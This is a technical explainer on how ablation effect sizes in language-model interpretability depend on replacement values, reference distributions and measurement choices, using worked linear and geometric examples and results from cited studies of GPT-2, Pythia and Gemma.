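# Comparing ablation effect sizes across models, layers and feature dictionaries

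## What an ablation measures and what a comparison claims

Ablation is a way to find out what one part of a neural network contributes to the output. A researcher runs the network on an input, replaces the part's value with one that carries no information about that input, runs the rest of the computation as usual, and measures how much the output changes. The method is widely used in interpretability research, which tries to explain the behaviour of trained networks by studying their internals.

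Researchers usually compare the resulting numbers between a fine-tuned model and the original, between layers, or between sets of learned features, and conclude that the model depends more on the ablated part in one case than in the other. That conclusion goes well beyond the two numbers, and seeing how far requires knowing what they measure.

### The parts of a language model

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every possible next token. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*. Its layers form a stack, and each layer reads the stream and adds something to it. In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, a study of a 7-billion-parameter model,

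z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where z(l) is the residual stream after layer l, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention block, and m(l) is the output of its MLP, a small feed-forward network. Attention is the only route from one token position to another. Each attention block contains several *attention heads* that work side by side; GPT-2 small, an old model that still serves as a test bed, has twelve in each of its twelve layers. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one score per token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*, and a standard function converts them into probabilities. Since every layer only adds to the stream, the logits are a sum of contributions from the heads and MLPs, apart from a normalising factor.

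Heads and layers are part of the model's architecture. Researchers also define parts of their own, most often with a *dictionary*, which is a sparse autoencoder or similar model that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an encoder that maps the vector to a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder that rebuilds the vector from that list. Each learned unit, with its activation and direction, is called a *latent*. Researchers train the dictionary on the language model's activations while keeping the language model frozen (*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, 2026). From here on, a *component* is any part that a researcher can intervene on, whether a head, a layer's output, a direction or a latent.

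*Fine-tuning* continues the training of an existing model on narrower data. It changes the weights but normally not the architecture. Each trained version of a model is a *checkpoint*.

### The ablation effect

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the effect of ablating component A in model M as

Δ(M, A) = P(M without A) − P(M)

or the performance of the ablated model minus the performance of the intact one. Their P is a loss, so a positive Δ means damage. With accuracy or a logit in place of P, damage comes out negative, and some papers reverse the subtraction to keep it positive. The sign is easy to check. The choices inside "M without A" and inside P are harder to spot, and there are five of them.

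An ablation's effect depends on which component the code removes, and even "zero out head 7" is easy to get wrong. GPT-2 concatenates the outputs of a layer's heads, multiplies the result by one output matrix, and then adds the product to the residual stream. A program that zeroes a head-sized slice after the multiplication removes a little of every head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error in existing code and compared it with a correct version on a word-copying task. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the effects from the two versions barely correlated (r = 0.057), and their five most important heads did not overlap.

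The next choice is the *replacement value*, which goes in place of the component's own value: zero, an average, the value from some other input, or a constant tuned to do the least harm. An average or a borrowed value comes from a set of inputs, the *reference distribution*, which affects what the ablation removes. If every sentence in that set has a singular subject, the average still encodes "singular", and the ablation leaves that information in place. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how language models learn to match verbs to their subjects. They report taking averages over a training set for one type of sentence and over the evaluation sentences themselves for the others. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), researchers often leave the replacement value, the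 reference distribution and the output measure implicit.

Token position matters because a component has a value at every token, and the experimenter may replace all of these values or only one. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) reports that the latents of a released dictionary were active at a median of 103 positions each in the texts it used. The usual protocol measures only at the position where the latent is most active.

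The remaining choice is the output measure. It may be accuracy, the log-probability of the right answer, a difference between two logits, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the whole next-token distribution has changed. Two published effects for the same head are comparable only if all five choices match, or if someone has shown that the mismatch doesn't distort the comparison.

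### Total, direct and indirect effects

A component can affect the output directly and through later components. Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit of the correct next token, and a later head B, reading what A wrote into the residual stream, adds 1 more. If we ablate A and let everything downstream respond, the logit falls by 3. This is the *total effect*, which an ordinary ablation measures. If we ablate A but hold B at its original value, the logit falls by 2, the *direct effect*. If B responds to the ablation but A's own contribution to the output stays in place, the logit falls by 1, the *indirect effect*. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes how to measure the last two. For the direct effect, the experimenter runs the model unchanged, then subtracts the head's output from the residual stream at the end and adds the replacement. For the indirect effect, the experimenter replaces the head's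 output during the run and restores the original at the end.

The routes can also offset each other. Say B normally adds nothing, but adds 2 whenever A's contribution is missing. The direct effect of ablating A is still a fall of 2, but the total effect is zero. McGrath and colleagues use a toy model of this form to describe self-repair, in which later components partly restore the output after an ablation. So a paper that measures direct effects and one that measures total effects may report different effects for the same head, even if both are correct.

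### From a larger number to greater dependence

When one ablation effect exceeds another, a researcher can claim that the number is larger, that the intervention did more damage, or that the model depends more on the component. *Dependence* here means how far a model's behaviour relies on the information the component carries. Researchers move quickly between these claims. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes head ablation as removing a head, measuring the change in performance and inferring how necessary the head is. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses a method similar to ablation, which swaps in values from a contrasting prompt. It ranks components from different layers by effect size and calls the attention block of layer 24 the most important.

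Inferring more damage from a larger number assumes that the output measure means the same thing in both cases. This is doubtful in an example from Yao and colleagues, who measure the gap in log-probability between the right and wrong forms of a verb. In the model pythia-1b, they isolated a small group of 18 neurons and one attention head that handles much of the agreement between subject and verb. On sentences with a noun between the subject and verb, such as "The key to the cabinet is", ablating the group cuts the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a loss of about 2.7, or 78%. On sentences with no intervening noun, the intact gap is 6.49 and the ablation removes about 4.3, or 67%. The simpler sentences therefore show a larger raw loss but a smaller proportional one, and anyone comparing the damage has to choose between these measures and justify the choice.

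Inferring dependence from damage requires further assumptions. Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into *deletion*, the loss of the information that the component carried, and *spoofing*, the harm done by misleading information in the replacement value. Only deletion reflects how much the model depends on the component. To estimate the share of spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that hurts the model least. Like a zero or an average, this constant carries no information about the input, so any extra damage from those replacements must be spoofing. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model should answer "John". For the median component, the least harmful constant did 33.0% of the damage of mean ablation and 11.1% of the damage of zero ablation. On that task, at least two thirds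 of a typical mean-ablation effect was therefore not deletion. If the share of spoofing differs between two components, the one with the larger effect may not be the one the model depends on more.

An ablation can also fail to detect that a model depends on a component. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows an example from the philosophy of causation in which two people throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if only one rock is removed, so testing the rocks one at a time would suggest that neither mattered. Two components that do the same job could both show an ablation effect near zero for the same reason. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated this exact situation in a large language model, and that the effects of several components usually add up, so each can be detected. However,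 backup components that act only after an ablation are well documented, so a small effect is weak evidence that a model does not use a component.

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should disclose the assumptions behind causal claims, and they list further conditions. The intervention must not activate a dormant parallel pathway, and the output measure must reflect the property of interest. For dictionaries, the learned directions must be the model's own, not one of many arbitrary ways to divide up its activations. None of the ten interpretability papers they audited had a section stating such assumptions. They chose the papers by hand and one person coded them, so the count does not estimate how common the omission is, though the sample includes some of the field's best-known work.

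Without these assumptions, an ablation supports a narrower claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* that interpretability claims should be stated in the language of causal inference, use refusal as their example. If an intervention changes how often a model refuses requests, it shows that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold on new kinds of prompts. Huang's conclusions are similarly modest. In the corrected experiment, ablating the five top-ranked heads one at a time reduced log-probability by an average of 0.412 nats on fresh copying examples, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. But Huang could not reliably show that the damage was specific to copying, and so claims only that the intervention had an effect, not that the heads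 play a particular role.

### What each comparison holds fixed

| Comparison | Stays the same | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of a model | Architecture, prompts, the component's address | Weights, and possibly the component's role |
| Layers of a model | Weights, prompts, output measure | The component, and how much computation follows it |
| Dictionaries for a model | Weights, usually the layer | The units, and often the token where the effect is measured |

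Comparing checkpoints looks like the cleanest of these, since "layer 15, head 7" exists in both versions and the experimenter can run identical code on each. In *Position*, Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026) want explanations to target the change between checkpoints, and they ask for matched conditions such as paired prompts. Sometimes the intervention needs matching too. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) compares models that contain different numbers of a certain type of head. Ablating only those heads would have removed none in some models and two or more in others, so the experiment ablates all attention in every model. This puts the models on an equal footing, but it measures the effect of all attention rather than of those heads specifically.

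Even with matching, the head at a given address may not keep the same function. When Yao and colleagues followed pythia-1b through its original training, heads 7 and 2 of layer 15 carried almost all of the information about the subject's number early on. By step 18,000, head 7 of layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so until the end. Accuracy on the task was 99.0% at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the last checkpoint. Anyone who ablated only head 7 of layer 15 at both checkpoints would see its effect shrink and might conclude that the model relied less on the subject's number, even though a different head was now carrying that information.

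That is a long stretch of pretraining, and fine-tuning may rearrange a model less. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) reports that largely the same set of components tracks entities in a base model and in its fine-tuned versions. It treats whether those components do the same work as a separate question that needs its own experiments. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) likewise checks whether the algorithm has changed when heads join or leave a circuit. A change in a component also doesn't establish that the model's dependence on it has changed. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models and found that the layers that changed most were largely not the layers where the causally important components were concentrated.

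Comparing layers avoids the problem of changed weights, but the components differ by design and are at different distances from the output. The top four in the temporal-preference ranking include the attention block of layer 24 and the MLP of layer 35. The attention block has eleven more layers after it than the MLP does, and components in those layers can amplify or compensate for the effect of ablating it. A total effect includes these downstream changes.

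A comparison between dictionaries keeps the model fixed but changes the unit being ablated, because two dictionaries fitted to the same activations need not contain the same latents. The position may also change, because under the usual protocol each dictionary's own activations determine where the effect is measured. Noël points out that researchers nevertheless report the number as a property of the latent. The choice of dictionary can also alter a comparison between layers. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) ran its ablation tests on two families of dictionaries for one model, Gemma-2-2B. The results peaked from layer 20 onwards with one family and in layers 6 to 9 with the other.

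The result of a comparison also depends on which effect is compared. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) ablates the 500 latents most relevant to a target class in a standard dictionary and in a new type of dictionary. The intended effect on the target's logit is similar, at 0.44 for the standard dictionary and 0.37 for the new one, but the unintended effect on other outputs is 0.30 for the standard dictionary and only 0.017 for the new one. Comparing intended effects alone would slightly favor the standard dictionary and miss the larger difference in unintended effects.

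## Choosing the replacement value: zero, mean, resample or optimal

An ablation replaces a component's output with another value, and the choice of value can change the measured effect by a factor of several. That factor varies between models, so two researchers can disagree about which of two models depends more on the same component if one replaces its output with zeros and the other with its mean.

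### What each method puts in place

Li and Janson call an ablation *total* if the replacement value is statistically independent of the input, and *partial* if it may depend on the input. A total ablation removes all the information about the current prompt that the component could pass to later layers. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are all total.

*Zero ablation* sets the component's output to zero. This removes both the output's variation across prompts and its average, which later layers receive whatever the prompt is. Zero ablation is suited to testing whether the model would still work without the component, for example when making the network smaller. Zero is harder to justify as a neutral value, because nothing in ordinary training leads later layers to treat it as "no information". The exception is a network trained with dropout, which zeroes random parts of the network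 during training. Li and Janson point out that zero ablation then measures lost information accurately, but that dropout also encourages redundancy, which lowers the effect of ablating any one component. Comparing zero-ablation effects between a model trained with dropout and one trained without it would therefore partly measure the difference in training method.

*Mean ablation* replaces the component's value with its average over the reference distribution. The average contribution remains, so the effect reflects how the model uses the component's variation around that average.

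*Resample ablation* replaces the component's value with the one it took on another, randomly chosen prompt. The model produces this value in normal use, but the value carries information about the wrong prompt.

*Counterfactual ablation* also borrows a value, from a partner prompt written to match the current one. For the sentence about Mary, John and the apple, the partner has the same wording with different names. For "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", a prompt from a task called Greater-Than, the partner changes the first year to 1801, so almost any ending fits. The effect then reflects only the information that differs between the two prompts. The method removes information only partially, because the borrowed value still reflects everything the prompts share. Some tasks also have no good partner prompts. Adding "not" to a sentence, for instance, shifts every later word by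 one position, so each value borrowed after that point belongs to a different word.

Li and Janson's *optimal ablation* uses the least harmful constant as the replacement value. They find this constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it with gradient descent.

Researchers use these names loosely. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) call their method resample ablation, but they take each replacement value from a corrupted copy of the current prompt, which makes it counterfactual ablation by Li and Janson's definitions. Their mean ablation also averages over corrupted prompts, which Li and Janson call counterfactual mean ablation. Before comparing two published effects, it helps to check where the replacement values came from as well as the method's name.

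Small details of the averaging also matter. Li and Janson averaged each component of GPT-2 small over 20,000 prompts, separately for each token position. Because the prompts differed in length, the average at the last position of the longest prompt would have been that prompt's own value, and substituting it would have changed nothing. They therefore pooled the positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. In zero ablation they left the first position unchanged, because it holds the same padding token in every prompt and carries no information about the input.

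The effect of resampling depends on how similar the prompts are. The Greater-Than prompts all follow one template, so a resampled value comes from the same position in a nearly identical sentence. The name prompts follow several templates, so a resampled value may come from an unrelated word. Li and Janson found relatively low resampling losses on the first task and high ones on the second, which they attribute to the templates. A component may therefore have a larger resample effect on one task than on another simply because that task's prompts are more varied.

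### A case simple enough to solve

Let h be the component's value on a given input, with mean m and variance v over the reference distribution. Suppose that the rest of the model reads it linearly, with weight w, so that the output is w·h plus terms that don't involve h. Replacing h with a constant c changes the output by w(c − h), and the average squared change is

w²[v + (m − c)²]

Setting c = 0 gives the zero-ablation effect, w²(m² + v), and setting c = m gives the mean-ablation effect, w²v. No other constant gives a smaller effect, so mean and optimal ablation are the same here. Li and Janson show that this holds whenever the output is linear in the component and the loss is squared error.

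Resampling replaces h with an independent draw that has the same mean and variance. Their difference has variance 2v, so the effect is 2w²v. Half of that comes from losing the information in h and half from the replacement's randomness.

Two hypothetical models, A and B, both have w = 1. The component has a larger average but varies less in model A (m = 3, v = 1) than in model B (m = 1, v = 2.25).

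| Replacement | Formula | Model A | Model B | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | w²(m² + v) | 10 | 3.25 | A |
| Mean (also optimal here) | w²v | 1 | 2.25 | B |
| Resample | 2w²v | 2 | 4.5 | B |

Model A appears to depend on the component about three times as much as model B under zero ablation, but less than half as much under mean or resample ablation. Of the 10 units in model A's zero-ablation effect, 9 come from the squared mean, which is the same on every input and so carries no information about the input. The order reverses whenever model A's lead in squared mean exceeds model B's lead in variance. In this linear case, resampling doubles both models' mean-ablation effects, so their ratio doesn't change.

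Fine-tuning could inflate a zero-ablation effect without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose further training adds 2 to the component's value on every input in model B, and subtracts 2 from a bias term later in the network. Every output stays the same, but m rises from 1 to 3 and the zero-ablation effect rises from 3.25 to 11.25. The mean-ablation and resample-ablation effects don't change.

Mean ablation can also miss a component's effect if the researcher averages the signed changes instead of squaring each one first, as the formulas above do. Increases then cancel decreases, and both mean and resample ablation give exactly zero however large w and v are. A mean-ablation effect near zero on an averaged, roughly linear quantity is therefore weak evidence that the component does nothing.

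Real networks are not linear, so even the order of the methods by effect size can change. Suppose that h is −1 on half the inputs and +1 on the other half, and that later layers use only h², which is always 1. Resampling h correctly gives an effect of zero. Mean ablation sets h to 0, a value it never takes, and changes the output from 1 to 0 on every input, even though no information was lost.

Li and Janson give a contrasting example, in which resampling overestimates the effect of losing a component's information. A classifier has two possible inputs with different labels and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. A model that had only lost this information should give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, about 0.69 nats. If the researcher inserts the component's value from the other input, the model gives all its probability to the wrong label, and the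 loss measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. Resampling would draw the wrong input about half the time, so its average effect would also be infinite.

### Optimal ablation

This example shows one form of spoofing, in which the model treats the input as a different one. In the other form, the replacement contradicts the remaining components' information about the prompt, and later layers receive a combination that did not occur in training. Li and Janson want an ablation that deletes the component's information with as little spoofing as possible. Since every total ablation deletes all of that information, they choose the one with the smallest effect.

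A constant always achieves this minimum. To see why, let g(a) be the average loss, measured against the intact model's predictions, when the component is fixed at a, and let a* be the value that minimizes g. Any total ablation draws its replacement from a distribution independent of the input, so its effect is the average of g(a) over that distribution. An average can't be smaller than the smallest value in it, so the effect is at least g(a*). Zero and mean ablation are special cases in which the distribution has a single value.

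Li and Janson compared six kinds of ablation on the name task, covering every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small. Their figures for zero and mean ablation, given earlier, come from this comparison. The effects below are measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact model.

| Replacement | Average effect | Optimal effect as a share of this effect (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
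|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

The rank correlations matter most for comparisons. Zero ablation orders the components quite differently from counterfactual ablation, while optimal ablation's ordering is closest to the counterfactual one. Li and Janson take this as support for their method, because a well-made partner prompt avoids most contradictions between the replacement and the rest of the model. The agreement isn't proof, though, because counterfactual ablation isn't known to give the right answer, and they themselves argue that it contains some spoofing.

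In the other columns, the optimal effect is 88.9% of the counterfactual effect for the median component, but averaged over all components, the counterfactual effect is more than eight times the optimal one. The two methods must therefore disagree sharply on the components with the largest counterfactual effects, which are usually the ones researchers want to compare.

The replacement value can also change the contrast between layers. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 XL on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They corrupted the subject of the sentence, restored the original output of a few neighbouring layers, and measured how much of the lost probability of the right answer came back. When they corrupted the subject with random noise, a common method, restoring five attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2%. Groups of five centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0% on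 average. When they replaced the subject with an optimal constant, the best group recovered 42.6% and the middle groups only 1.7%. The best group therefore recovered about 25 times as much as the middle groups, compared with about three times as much under noise. The larger ratio isn't necessarily more accurate, but anyone quoting either ratio should say how the experiment corrupted the subject.

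The replacement value also affects how close a circuit appears to be to the best possible one. A *circuit* is a small set of components and connections meant to account for a behaviour, and researchers test one by ablating everything outside it. Earlier researchers had identified a circuit for the name task by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size that Li and Janson could find had a loss 29% lower than the hand-built circuit's. Under the other methods, automatically found circuits with fewer connections had losses 84% to 85% lower than the hand-built circuit's.

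### Whether the smallest effect is a common scale

Optimal ablation has an advantage for comparing models because its result doesn't depend on how each model encodes the component's information. The optimal effect stays the same in the example above, where training shifted the component by 2 and a later bias cancelled the shift. It also stays the same if a model encodes the information in some other reversible way and later layers decode it. In both cases, the researcher can still reach the same outputs by varying the constant, so the smallest loss is unchanged. The result of zero ablation depends on the encoding even when the only difference is a shift. Mean ablation is unaffected by a shift, but its result can change with a nonlinear encoding. Resampling is unaffected by either, but its effect includes the harm from information about the wrong prompt.

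With optimal ablation, however, the researcher fits a new constant for every model and task, so the effects share a rule for choosing the intervention but not the intervention itself. That is acceptable if the question is how well each model could do without the component's information. Even then, a difference between effects can come from the fitting in several ways.

Gradient descent finds a good constant but may miss the best one. A worse constant raises the measured effect, so a model in which the search goes badly will appear to depend more on the component than it does. Repeating the search from several starting points would show how large this error is. The researcher should also fit the constant on some prompts and measure the effect on others, as Li and Janson did for factual recall, holding back 40% of the data.

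The smallest achievable loss also depends on how many constants are fitted. Li and Janson fitted a separate constant for most token positions when testing single components, but used one constant at all positions for circuits. Fitting more constants can only lower the minimum loss, so results from the two set-ups are not interchangeable. For attention heads, they fitted the constant in the head's own output space, which is much smaller than the residual stream. A constant fitted in the full stream could have changed parts of it that the head can never reach, which would have partly added something new to the model.

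The optimal effect also reflects more than deletion. If a component always carries precise information about the input, there may be no value that later layers would treat as "unknown", in which case some spoofing is unavoidable. The fitted constant might also activate a mechanism that the model didn't rely on before, which would make the component look less important than it is. Li and Janson think this is unlikely on complex tasks, because a model that kept many dormant mechanisms would be wasting capacity, but the evidence for self-repair weakens this argument.

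Despite these problems, the optimal effect is a useful check on the simpler methods. If the mean-ablation effect is ten times the optimal effect in one model and about equal to it in another, comparing the two models' mean-ablation effects largely measures how much they differ in spoofing.

### Cases where the choice changed the result, and where it didn't

In an informal experiment on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, zero and mean ablation gave different answers about which attention head drives a latent. The latent, one of about 16,000 in the dictionary, was active when a word or phrase appeared for the second time. Under zero ablation, head 3 seemed to drive it, because ablating that head cut the latent's activation by 57%, while ablating head 6 cut it by 12%. Under mean ablation, ablating head 3 *raised* the activation by 7%. The largest change under mean ablation for any head listed was a 14%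 rise from ablating head 2, which had made almost no difference under zero ablation.

The experiment shows that the claim about head 3 depends on the replacement value, but not which result to believe. Head 3 may still contribute to the latent. The average came from the same prompts as the test, all of which contained a repeated token. If head 3 normally signals a repeat, its average output may contain much of that signal, and inserting the average would leave the signal in place. Replacing the head's output with its average over text without repetitions would have been a better test. The experiment also measured the latent's average activation, so the cancellation described earlier could hide a real contribution.

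A larger study by Bayat Makou and colleagues needs to be read with the same care. They studied five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the prompt. They grouped tokens into bands by how common they were in the training data and extracted a separate circuit for each band. The circuits differed, which might mean that the models process rare and common tokens differently. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues added the connections found in only one band's circuit to the core shared by all the circuits, and measured how much accuracy improved on each band.

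When values from corrupted prompts replaced everything outside the circuit, these connections helped their own band slightly more than the others, by 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. This advantage was statistically significant in all five models. Under zero ablation it was at most 0.012, and it changed sign in two models. Under mean ablation it was not significant in any model. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the small advantage looks like a product of the resampling.

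The evidence for that is weaker than it first appears. Under zero ablation, the three largest models almost never answer correctly, and adding the connections raises their accuracy by at most 0.004, so an advantage of 0.02 could not appear there. In the smallest model, the added connections reduce accuracy on every kind of band. Only the 160-million-parameter model gives an informative result. Its accuracy rises by 0.127 both on the connections' own band and on the others.

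Mean ablation gives even less support. In the three largest models, the advantage under mean ablation is bigger than under resampling, though the results are too noisy for it to reach significance:

| Model | Advantage under resampling | Advantage under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.016 | 0.068 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.028 | 0.069 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.023 | 0.048 |

An effect can be significant under one ablation method and not under another even when the two results don't reliably differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues make this point about their second task, subject-verb agreement. One model's advantage was 0.019 under resampling and 0.002 under zero ablation. Only the first was significant, but a direct test found no reliable difference between the methods (p = 0.22). The same caution applies to the copying results. Their main finding doesn't depend on this, because under resampling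 the connections helped other bands nearly as much as their own, whether or not the small remaining advantage for their own band is real.

In other studies, changing the replacement value did not change the main conclusions. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used zero ablation to test whether removing a task's own circuit lowers accuracy more than removing another task's, then repeated the experiments with mean ablation, using averages over corrupted prompts. For circuits made of attention heads and MLPs, the drops in accuracy under the two ablations had a correlation of 0.97. With their main method of finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's under zero ablation, and by 1.6 points more under mean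 ablation. For circuits made of individual neurons, the difference was large under both, at 29.4 points with zero ablation and 36.1 with mean ablation. The choice of replacement also mattered little in *Successor Heads*.

A high correlation protects large contrasts better than small ones. Li and Subramani also report the *necessity* of each circuit, which is the extra accuracy lost by ablating the circuit instead of a random set of the same size, as a fraction of the model's normal accuracy. Their neuron circuits for two versions of Llama-3.2-3B, the base model and the version fine-tuned to follow instructions, give these averages over the six tasks:

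| Llama-3.2-3B | Necessity under zero ablation | Necessity under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Mean ablation shows no difference between the model and its fine-tuned version, but a reader who saw only the zero-ablation results might conclude that fine-tuning had made the model less dependent on its circuits. Li and Subramani make no claim about this pair, and the gap under zero ablation could be noise. But people do report gaps of about this size between a model and its fine-tuned version, and this one disappears under mean ablation even though the study's overall results are robust.

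### Whether the ablation defines the task

Some researchers go further and conclude from cases like these that a set of prompts has no correct circuit until someone chooses an ablation, because the ablation helps define the task. To complete "Mary gave the apple to", for example, the model must work out that a name should come next and then choose the right one. Zero ablation can disrupt both steps. Replacing activations with their average over prompts that all call for a name preserves the first step and disrupts only the second. The two methods may therefore identify different components as important, and both may be right.

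Others argue that a clearly stated research question determines which ablation to use. In their view, zero ablation tests what it takes to produce a behaviour from scratch, while resampling tests how the model typically behaves when a component's information is wrong. They see mean ablation as only an approximation to resampling.

Defenders of mean ablation reply that a resampled value pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. In one test, Pythia-2.8B had to name an athlete's sport from three options while the experimenters ablated all its activations. Mean ablation left accuracy at 33%, the same as guessing, while resampling reduced it to zero. If the aim is to measure the effect of missing information, the mean-ablation result is much closer to what one would expect.

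Part of this disagreement is about when to take the average. In the linear example, resampling many times for each input, averaging the outputs and then scoring the change gives w²v, the same as mean ablation. Scoring each resampled output first and then averaging the scores gives 2w²v. In a nonlinear network, averaging the outputs and averaging the component's values can give different answers, so mean ablation is not always a good substitute for averaging the resampled outputs.

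The reference distribution matters at least as much as the method. A mean over name prompts keeps the information that a name comes next, but a mean over ordinary web text would remove it, much as zero ablation does. A description of "mean ablation" is therefore incomplete unless the researcher states what the mean was taken over.

The prompts used to compute the mean can therefore change the result of a comparison. Suppose that fine-tuning makes a model rely more on a head that signals "a name comes next", but doesn't change how the model chooses between names. Ablating the head to its mean over name prompts would show no change in its importance, while ablating it to its mean over web text would show an increase. Both results are correct, but reporting only one as "the model's dependence on this head" will mislead readers interested in the other.

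To test a claim that a model depends on certain information, the reference distribution should vary in that information and stay fixed in everything else. Mean ablation is a reasonable default, with optimal ablation as a check where fitting the replacement value is practical. Zero ablation is best kept for questions about removing a component entirely. When one model is a fine-tune of the other, the researcher must also decide which model's mean to use. If two defensible replacements rank the models in opposite orders, the researcher should report both effects and not claim that either model's effect is larger.

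## Checking for activations the model never produces

In one form of spoofing, the replacement value is inconsistent with the rest of the model's state. This creates an *off-distribution activation*, a state that the model doesn't produce on ordinary inputs. Such states make comparisons particularly unreliable, because two models that agree on every ordinary input can react quite differently to the same off-distribution state.

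*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a tiny network that can be extended to show this. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and adds them up with weights (0, 2, 1), so its output is x. A second network with the same hidden values but weights (0, 0, 1) also returns x for every input. Both networks get x from the third hidden value and give the first a weight of zero. The second value is always zero, but if it were nonzero, it would change the first network's output and not the second's.

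We now ablate the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 in both networks by removing the hidden state's component along it. The hidden values become (x/2, −x/2, x). The first network's output is now 2(−x/2) + x = 0, while the second still returns x. If the component along v is instead set to any constant c, the first network returns √2·c whatever the input, so mean and optimal ablation also remove x from its output. By any of these measures, the first network depends entirely on v and the second not at all, although they do the same computation on every ordinary input.

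The example assumes that the three hidden values are the network's real parts. Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating the hidden layer's axes would make v look like the genuine direction, so the conclusion depends on what we first choose to count as a component.

### Natural parts can make an unnatural whole

Resampling can still put the model in a state it never produces, because a replacement value taken from a real run may not fit with the other activations in the run where it is inserted. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) prefers counterfactual ablation because its replacement values come from real runs, and warns that zero and mean ablation can push activations off distribution.

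*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose all the states a model produces for one class of inputs lie in a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the edge. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the origin, at least 41% further out than any state the model produces for that class.

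Nearly every other shape has the same problem. If no such patch can move a state out of a set, the set must contain every combination of the values its coordinates take, because patching one coordinate at a time can build any of them. The coordinates must therefore be free to vary independently. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shape that meets this condition is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

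Resampling a head's output leaves the rest of the current prompt's residual stream unchanged. The result is sure to be natural only if the head's output varies independently of the rest of the stream, which is unlikely when all the heads process the same text. Replacing the whole layer at every token position avoids the mismatch. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that when the replacement comes from a prompt of the same length, the model gives exactly that prompt's output. But this replaces the entire input, so it doesn't measure the effect of a single component.

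The same ablation can also produce more unusual activations in one model than in another. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most involved in each of several grammatical phenomena, first with zeros and then with averages over grammatical sentences. The accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the first five, the average activations were almost zero, so the two methods inserted nearly the same value. GPT-2's averages were often far from zero, so zero ablation moves its units further from their usual values, and a comparison of its effect sizes with Llama's would partly reflect that difference.

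### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Interventions commonly produce off-distribution states. Grant and colleagues tested three widely used interventions on language models and found that all of them moved activations away from the natural distribution. One of the three replaced an activation with a dictionary's reconstruction of it, which is a step in many experiments on latents before anything is ablated.

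Grant and colleagues call a divergence *harmless* if it has no effect on later layers' computations. For example, suppose the next step multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, and the intervention adds a vector d with Wd = 0. Then W(h + d) = Wh, so nothing downstream changes, however large d is. A divergence is *pernicious* if it activates *hidden pathways*, which are parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs but affect the output under the intervention.

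They illustrate pernicious divergence with a small circuit that takes four numbers and has three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. A positive total of the units' outputs means class A, and a total of zero means class B. The example uses four natural inputs, two from each class. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class-B input switches the decision to A, as intended. For one of the two class-B inputs, however, the entire positive total comes from the third unit, which outputs zero on all four natural inputs.

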